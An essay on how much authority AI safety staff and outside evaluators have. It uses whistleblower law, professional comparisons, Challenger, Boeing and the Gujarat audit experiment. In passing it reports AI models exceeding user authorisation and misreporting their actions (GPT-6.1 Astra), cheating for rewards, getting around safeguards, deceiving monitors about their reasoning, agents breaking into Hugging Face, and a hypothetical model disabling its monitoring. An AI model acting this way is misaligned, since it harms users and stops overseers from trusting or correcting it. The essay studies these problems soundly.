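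Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both houses. Grassley is a Republican, but Democratic control won't necessarily hurt the bill, which has supporters in both parties.

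A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws, which since August 2026 have included the AI Act. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Failing to do so is itself illegal, so an employee can report it before anyone is hurt. If her employer then takes action against her, it has to prove that it did so for some other reason. But the directive takes effect through member states' own laws and may do little for someone employed in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

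None of these laws would automatically have saved the three researchers' jobs. Because they deny leaking anything, they would have to argue that OpenAI fired them for concerns they raised through permitted channels. OpenAI would answer that it fired them for mishandling information. But a lawsuit could force the company to show a court its investigation file.

### How far the fear reaches

Dismissals can also silence people who have not been threatened. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that they won't be candid with auditors. These claims come from one side of a dispute, and colleagues who are afraid to speak can hardly confirm them in public.

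Whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for firing the three, it hasn't explained what they did, so a cautious employee has to avoid everything they might have done. If the company had announced that it fired them for using Signal, the remaining staff could have deleted the app and kept talking to METR. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which can also protect the people it dismisses. But it could publish clear rules for contact with outside researchers without discussing anyone's case.

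Even a small risk of dismissal can be expensive for staff with valuable unvested options. If an employee has $4.8 million in unvested options and thinks that raising a concern carries a 0.1% chance of losing her job, the expected cost to her is $4,800. If she hears that a colleague was dismissed and raises her estimate to 2%, the expected cost rises to $96,000. She might still report a model that was plainly about to cause a disaster, but keep quiet about an odd result that needed another week of testing.

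Before October, some staff were still willing to speak out. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed a July 2026 petition calling for AI companies to slow down. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and this one was also safer because it disclosed no secrets. To find out what the dismissals changed, researchers would need to compare how staff behaved before and after them.

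METR and Redwood Research could count how often OpenAI's staff contacted them in the months before and after the dismissals, and do the same for other companies' staff. A drop at OpenAI alone would suggest that the dismissals deterred staff, provided the company had not changed its rules at the same time. Counting reports to the internal hotline would be less informative, because a fall could mean more fear or fewer problems. It would be better to ask staff after each incident whether they had noticed warning signs and told anyone. If many had noticed and kept quiet, the investigators could ask why.

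People who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to admit it in a survey. A list experiment can partly solve this problem. Researchers show half the staff, chosen at random, four harmless statements and ask each person only how many are true for them. They show the other half the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a safety concern for fear of losing my job". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of staff have kept quiet, although no individual has admitted to it.

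The method needs many participants. If all 373 safety staff in the Glass.ai count took part, and their answers typically differed from the average by about one statement, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. An estimate of 30% would then be compatible with anything from 10% to 50%. A direct question in an anonymous survey would give a more precise answer if staff trusted the anonymity, but people whose colleagues had to unlock their phones for company investigators may not trust it.

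## What authority safety staff have, compared with doctors, engineers and compliance officers

Dismissal is a weaker threat in some occupations than in others. An anaesthetist can refuse a hospital's instruction to put a patient under with faulty equipment. If she is dismissed for refusing, she keeps her licence, and the hospital has to find another licensed anaesthetist who will agree and risk losing theirs. Ines, the tester who wants a two-month delay, doesn't have this protection, because her company can give her job to anyone it likes and her successor risks no licence by approving the launch.

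### Where professional autonomy comes from

The anaesthetist has professional autonomy, which is the power of an occupation to set and apply its own standards even when employers or clients object. The sociologist Eliot Freidson studied it, mostly in medicine. In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), he contrasted it with markets, where customers decide what work gets done, and bureaucracies, where managers do. On his account, a profession keeps control of its work by deciding who can enter it, holding a legal monopoly through licences, sharing a code that puts good work above profit, and disciplining its own members.

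Suppose AI testers had all of this. Ines and any replacement would have learned the same standards before a company hired them. The law would require a licensed tester's signature before a launch, so executives couldn't pass the job to a product manager. A common code would forbid testers to approve a model that switches off its monitoring tool, and a board of other testers could bar anyone who did from the profession. The company could still dismiss Ines, but it would gain little because any replacement would be bound by the same rules.

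| | American doctors | Engineers in US industry | Compliance officers | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls entry | Medical schools, examiners and residency programmes | Employers, who usually want an accredited degree | Employers | Employers |
| Licence | Required | Most are exempt | Rare outside finance | None |
| Shared code | Yes | Yes | Yes, but voluntary | None |
| Discipline by peers | State boards, mostly doctors | Only for those with a licence | Very little | None |

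AI safety staff have scarce skills, which give some of them bargaining power, but that power belongs to individuals and lasts only as long as the shortage. The nearest thing they have to a professional code is the safety policy that each large company writes for itself and can rewrite, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

A licence would be hard to design now. Medical boards can punish a doctor for falling below the accepted standard of care because doctors largely agree on what that standard is. Competent AI researchers disagree about whether Ines's result should stop a launch, and tests that seem adequate this year may be useless for next year's models. Most people qualified to write a licensing exam also work for AI companies or hope to.

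Freidson also didn't think professions police themselves well. For *Doctoring Together* (1975), he studied a large medical group practice, where doctors who thought a colleague incompetent mostly talked to him privately or stopped sending him patients. Autonomy can therefore protect bad work from outsiders as well as good work from employers.

### What AI ethics staff ran into

Before safety teams grew, technology companies hired people to deal with the ethics of their products, and two interview studies describe how they fared. The studies are now dated, and the staff they describe worried mainly about discrimination and privacy, but those staff lacked formal authority in much the same way as Ines.

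For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed Silicon Valley employees responsible for ethics. The colleagues of these "ethics owners" assumed that most problems have technical solutions, that talented engineers can work out the right answer for themselves, and that ethics has to be compatible with profit. To be heard, the ethics owners had to work within those assumptions. They produced checklists and tools that engineers would use, but had much more trouble asking whether the company should build a product at all.

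For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed about 25 people who had tried to bring ethics into product development. They found that company policies, daily practice and results had little to do with one another. Product teams worked toward launch dates, so they saw concerns raised late as obstacles. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Ethics staff had no right to be consulted and had to persuade each team anew, so they relied on relationships that frequent reorganisations broke up. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, especially for staff from marginalised groups.

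Neither study measured how often ethics staff succeeded, and both relied on what a few people chose to say. Their findings may also apply less well to today's safety staff, because a safety tester can often produce a number, such as how frequently a model misreports its actions, and companies have written thresholds for some dangerous capabilities.

Reorganisation is still a problem, or at least a source of dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Staff who moved to other departments but kept the same duties might lose little formal authority, because they had little to begin with, but they could lose the colleagues who would have backed them in an argument.

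### Symbolic compliance

A company can employ safety staff, publish a policy and hold review meetings without changing what it releases. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organization shows concern for a rule by creating offices and procedures but leaves its main decisions unchanged. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of it from employment law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded with visible measures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Managers came to treat these procedures as what the law required, and eventually judges did too, so employers helped to define the law that was supposed to restrain them.

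Edelman's 1992 study of 346 organisations traced how such offices and rules spread after the law passed. She and her colleagues later examined 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures, often without asking whether they worked. This is good evidence of what impressed judges but weaker evidence that the offices achieved nothing, and some did achieve something. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to diversify management. The largest gains came when employers made particular people or committees responsible for results.

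AI regulation has developed in a similar order. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. These frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Edelman's theory suggests a risk that regulators will check whether a company has the right documents and pay little attention to its launches. But putting a company's own policy into law can also strengthen it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a safety employee who objects to a breach can say that it breaks the law as well as a promise.

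Privacy officers are the most encouraging comparison. Bamberger and Mulligan first interviewed nine leading chief privacy officers in the US, then extended the research to four European countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). In the US and Germany, they found officers with access to senior executives, staff inside the business units and a say in how products worked. American privacy law was vague, which on Edelman's account should have encouraged empty procedures. But the Federal Trade Commission was bringing cases under broad standards, and state laws forced companies to disclose data breaches. Executives couldn't predict what would get them into trouble, so they came to depend on privacy officers' judgment.

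The privacy officers were known as leaders in their field, and they were describing their own influence. Ari Waldman, a law professor, interviewed engineers and others who designed products for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found that little of the officers' ambitious view of privacy reached them. Both accounts can be true, because an executive can have influence at the top of a company but much less further down. The authority of AI safety staff may likewise depend less on their title than on how much their employer fears an outsider who can investigate and punish it.

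### Challenger and Boeing

Experts with formal authority can still be overruled. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and they recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers disputed their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the company's objection, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

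*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's years of research in the records, argues that the engineers had come to accept the risk along with the managers who overruled them. Hot gas had damaged the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, found a reason to consider it acceptable and approved the next flight. Damage the design had never allowed for became normal, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, the engineers were asking NASA to reject a risk they had helped to certify, and their data linking the damage to cold looked weak because the seals had also been damaged on a warm day.

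Thiokol effectively had a veto over the Challenger launch, since NASA would not launch against its contractor's recommendation. American engineering societies also had codes that put public safety first. But the people who controlled the veto wanted to keep NASA as a customer, and the codes didn't specify how much O-ring damage was too much. The effect of a similar veto for AI testers would depend on who held it and how many odd results they had already accepted.

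Some of Boeing's engineers had authority from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which lets manufacturers select employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees have the legal power to withhold approval, but Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House transportation committee investigated how the aircraft had been certified. Its 2020 report cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

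The survey doesn't show how many of them approved something they should have refused, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But the committee described specific failures. In 2013, Boeing staff wanted to present the flight control software later implicated in both crashes as an extension of an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised employees agreed.

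Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the regulator to approve these appointments and penalises supervisors who interfere with the work. Congress left the engineers' formal powers much as they were and tried to reduce the company's control over them.

### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards suffice. The group makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or designee can accept or reject. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

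The advisory group cannot delay a launch by failing to reach a view, because the chief executive can decide without it. The framework states explicitly that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive or a designee appoints its members to one-year terms, chooses the chair and decides whether to reappoint them. By contrast, Boeing's authorised engineers had powers that came from outside the company.

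Ines's finding would count under this framework only if the model had reached the "High" threshold in at least one of the three kinds of dangerous capability OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical, hacking, and the ability to improve AI itself. OpenAI puts undermining safeguards in a separate category for further research. If the model had reached the threshold, the company would have to show that its safeguards could withstand the behaviour Ines found. The advisory group would then try to recommend measures that were "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and a two-month delay would hardly fit that description.

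The rule for the most dangerous models is stricter, at least on paper. Development should halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking, and it launched the model that month with stronger safeguards. The rule may well have forced OpenAI to build protections it would otherwise have skipped. But the executive who had the final say on whether they were good enough is also responsible for the company's revenue.

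OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's exemption for a company without a significant lead, though OpenAI again judges whether it has met them.

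The board has the strongest claim to independence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI, including the board's duty to ignore investors' interests on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the company's restructuring. A director who voted for Ines's delay therefore could not be accused of neglecting shareholders, but the director would still need to hear about the result in time. Any employee can ask for a summary of the tests and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to secrecy limits, so Ines could at least find out whether her finding had reached the top of the company.

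These procedures may change soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

Anthropic has had a post with more authority, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model was too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Staff could also report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. The choice of officer matters, though. In 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, who would be hard to intimidate but also had an enormous stake in Anthropic's success.

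Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework", took effect in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust also gets regular briefings. These powers don't include a right to stop a launch, but they could give the trustees the technical advice they lack. A reviewer who agreed with Ines could pass her argument on to people who don't work for the executives.

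### The model OpenAI shelved

Under these written rules, safety staff at both companies can advise, but executives decide. The advice can still matter, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI planned to release the model, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because of concerns its own researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

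In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always report truthfully what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

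This closely resembles Ines's case, and OpenAI held the model back before any customer had used it. That counts against the claim that safety staff can never stop a release. The timing was also awkward for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a new model on the same day and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin.

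But shelving the model only delayed one product, and OpenAI had several others to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, and it said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It also kept the underlying model for further training.

The fault was also bad for business, because customers who use a model to write software or manage their files don't want it to exceed its instructions and lie about the result. A product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk could have opposed the launch for that reason, so it is harder to credit the safety staff in particular. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny as well. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, it had just paused some training, and its president was due at the White House the next day.

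If OpenAI had released the model, its safety staff would have looked powerless. The decision not to release it is less informative about their authority, because OpenAI had product quality and public relations reasons to hold it back as well as safety ones. It would help to know whether anyone senior argued for launching, and whether Jain's team objected before the company began to worry about publicity. A better test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff considered dangerous.

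Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos in April seems closer to that, since the model's hacking skills were valuable to customers. But in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for such dangers, said the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. He described "overwhelmingly clear" feedback from early trials, after which the company chose a limited launch. His team probably influenced how Anthropic released the model, but it may not have had to overturn a plan.

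### The computing power OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Superalignment team fared much worse. In July 2023, the company announced the team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips.

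Superalignment asked for computing power and didn't get it, even though a co-founder led the team, while the staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra got its release delayed. These two cases contradict the view of one commenter in the debate about safety culture, who thought companies resist a delayed release far more than a claim on their computing power.

The form of the promise may explain much of this. It covered four years, so nobody could prove in any given month that OpenAI had broken it. It was also for a fixed amount of computing power, and the company was growing very fast. If OpenAI's total tripled in a year, the promised 20% would be less than 7% of the new total, so OpenAI could have kept the promise while giving safety a shrinking share. The Astra team, by contrast, had a particular model, a launch date and two tests on which the model did worse than the previous version.

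OpenAI can find computing power for safety when the need seems urgent. The monitoring it introduced in August 2026 adds an overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This figure isn't comparable to the share promised to Superalignment in 2023, which was for research rather than for monitoring models. But the monitoring followed a public break-in, while the long-term research had no similar event behind it and, if it succeeded, would have brought benefits only years later.

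### Staff who think some models are too dangerous to release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe that the companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. In Infobae's summary, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), researchers described models that learn to cheat for rewards during training, even by getting around safeguards, and that sometimes give false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were and would put profit first, as Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* also reports.

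Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but it doesn't show what proportion of several thousand employees agree, and the most alarmed people had the most reason to talk to a reporter. The report also doesn't yet show that these employees are powerless. The models they worry about are unreleased, so executives haven't overruled them on the main question. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

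Some AI safety staff think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. The lack of a profession hurts them most when they disagree like this. When doctors disagree about a treatment, their professional bodies can review the evidence and issue guidance that a hospital would find awkward to ignore. AI safety staff have no such body, so an executive who wants to launch a model can usually find a competent researcher who thinks it is safe enough, and sincerely follow that advice.

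A veto over releases would also not cover models used only inside the company, which are part of what worries staff. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The company already uses an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, heavily for coding and generating data, and in August it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in also happened during an internal test. OpenAI's framework does cover some systems that only its own staff use, and it requires safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical threshold. But internal use often has no launch date, which makes it much less clear when a worried employee should object or what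 she should ask the company to delay.

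## How funding and access affect evaluators, nonprofits and academics

A third-party evaluator can examine a model that a company uses only internally, without waiting for a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. An evaluator's staff also don't rely on those companies for salaries or promotions.

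Evaluators, nonprofits and academics still depend on others for money and for access to models and data that only the companies hold. Suppose Ines, the tester from the earlier examples, leaves her company to work for an evaluator. Her old employer can no longer fire her for a harsh report, but it can refuse to let her test its next model.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures emissions on three visits and sends the results to the state's pollution regulator, which can fine or close a factory that breaks the limits. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. An honest audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up their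 readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with a different system. They worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

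- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

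In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the firms told the truth much more often when the factory neither chose nor paid them. Selection, with the new system attracting more honest auditors, therefore doesn't fully explain the difference.

The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. An honest report posed a real risk to them, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

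Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory that can choose its auditor will favour a lenient one even if someone occasionally checks the readings, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. An industry that adopted only one of the changes therefore shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

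### Who pays METR, and who lets it in

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how AI evaluation compares with the two systems in Gujarat. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, on terms set out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | Usual audit in Gujarat | Reformed audit in Gujarat | METR at OpenAI |
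|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigator | The factory | Researchers, at random | OpenAI |
| Who paid | The factory | A common pool | METR's donors, though OpenAI gave free use of its models |
| Who repeated the work | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | No outside body |
| Who received the results | The regulator | The regulator | OpenAI, then the public after redactions |

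METR's funding is closer to that of the reformed system. It comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. It can't pay salaries with this access, but it also uses it for general research and engineering, so METR's costs would rise if a company withdrew it.

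METR's independence is already expensive. Barnes, who leads METR, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it has to compete with frontier AI companies to hire the people it needs. Just as the fee in Gujarat had to be high enough to pay for honest measurements, METR's donors have to pay enough to attract people who can tell when a company's safety argument is wrong.

Other research organisations accept company money. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that the organisation gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but also has funding and contracts from large AI companies such as Google. Epoch AI created a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, and did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its model's score on the benchmark. Readers who knew about the funding would have had a reason to check the score, though the late disclosure doesn't show that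 the score was wrong.

METR is closer to the usual system on access. OpenAI invited the investigators and decided what they could investigate. They could examine events between 26 June and 13 July, but not earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's investigation and its plans to prevent another incident were also out of scope. METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether the company had responded adequately.

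Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It planned to host the investigators for two days, but invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and METR says the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from the general terms of the investigation. It allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes a removal. The published findings were unflattering and included an estimate that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

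In a footnote, METR says it knew the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive claims.

Refusing payment doesn't solve this problem. An auditor in Gujarat might go easy on a factory to get hired again, and METR had a reason to go easy on OpenAI because companies might then invite it back. METR's motive is much better, since the public benefits from future investigations, but it could still lead to a softer report. METR's staff are constrained if they keep their views but leave some out of the report, and captured if they gradually come to see the softer version as the fair one.

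Readers can't see which sentences changed. METR could let a regulator or another evaluator compare the private and public versions and say whether they differ in substance. This would be a little like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, except that the second investigator would check what METR left out rather than whether METR was right.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and called for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has. The board investigates air crashes in the US, has legal power to demand evidence and doesn't need an airline's goodwill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for companies to investigate the causes of their most serious incidents, ideally through independent researchers. Evaluators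 also depend on company staff who will talk to them, and OpenAI later dismissed its technical contact for METR.

### Whether METR has criticised the companies

METR's terms with AI companies have improved. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR didn't regard that work as an audit. For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they "had no editorial control".

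METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic's work. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of AI systems automating its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

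This is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise its reasoning, but weaker evidence that the evaluator can find what the company doesn't want it to find. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

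In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of its own AI tools. The finding bears on a possibility that METR had accused the company of overlooking six months earlier. It is less clear whether the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic. It could alarm regulators, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might see the finding as a reason to buy. A finding that threatened both Anthropic's reputation for safety and its revenue would better test METR's independence.

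### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic had a small precedent for this. According to METR, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

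Embedded evaluators could solve some of the problems with the Hugging Face investigation. They wouldn't have to wait for an incident and an invitation, and they might hear about a worrying result while the staff who found it were still arguing about what it meant. Ines, for example, could have shown them her test before the launch.

Even with the pledges, companies are in a strong position if they can choose the evaluators, limit what the evaluators publish and dismiss them. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff every day may also begin to think like them, much as the fixed-fee agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured the side they advised. Rotating evaluators regularly might help, but Gujarat's rule against a firm auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row didn't stop the false readings.

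Governments could copy more of the Gujarat reforms. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to pay evaluators and assign them to companies at random. Evaluators would have a legal right to publish, subject to redactions that someone other than the company approved, and a second team would repeat some of their tests. The main practical difficulty is that few organisations can test frontier models, so the public body might repeatedly be choosing between the same two or three.

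Even then, AI evaluations would be harder to check than the audits in Gujarat. There, another team could measure a factory's emissions again with the same equipment and see whether they exceeded a legal limit. Competent AI evaluators can disagree about how dangerous the same test result is, so it would be much harder to pay them for being right than for agreeing with each other.

### What company money does to research

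Medicine has the most evidence on whether funding affects researchers' conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared studies sponsored by drug or medical device companies with other studies.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug on each measure, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find that it worked and about 67 to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. There was too little evidence to tell whether sponsored studies underreported harms.

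Sponsored studies did no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, and were more likely to report proper blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks miss something. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions two possibilities, how a sponsor frames the question and how it designs the study. For example, a company could run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a poor alternative.

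In the same article, Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calls this "definitive evidence" that company funding biases drug studies. The review itself is more cautious, rating the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies may also prefer to fund large trials of drugs that have already done well in small ones, which would produce some of the difference even if the funding had no influence.

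*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with company funding became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite each other and recent work.

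These figures suggest that companies influence which topics get attention. They don't show that company-funded papers reach different conclusions, or even that the money caused the citations. Companies may choose strong researchers, and their money may pay for experiments that other researchers can't afford.

Counting authors instead of grants gives a much larger figure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. Nearly 28% had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 more than one in three did. Bosten and Kleinberg count every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but stress that having a conflict doesn't mean acting on it. They note that the field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts at its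 conferences, and suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form.

They also suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would resemble the comparison of audit firms in Gujarat. If the same people began to describe their results more favourably after joining, selection couldn't explain the change, though they might have learned something there.

### How companies could influence honest researchers

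A company can influence a field without corrupting anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views already suit them and don't interfere with their work. Those researchers publish more, get promoted and train more students, so the field's views shift even though every paper is honest.

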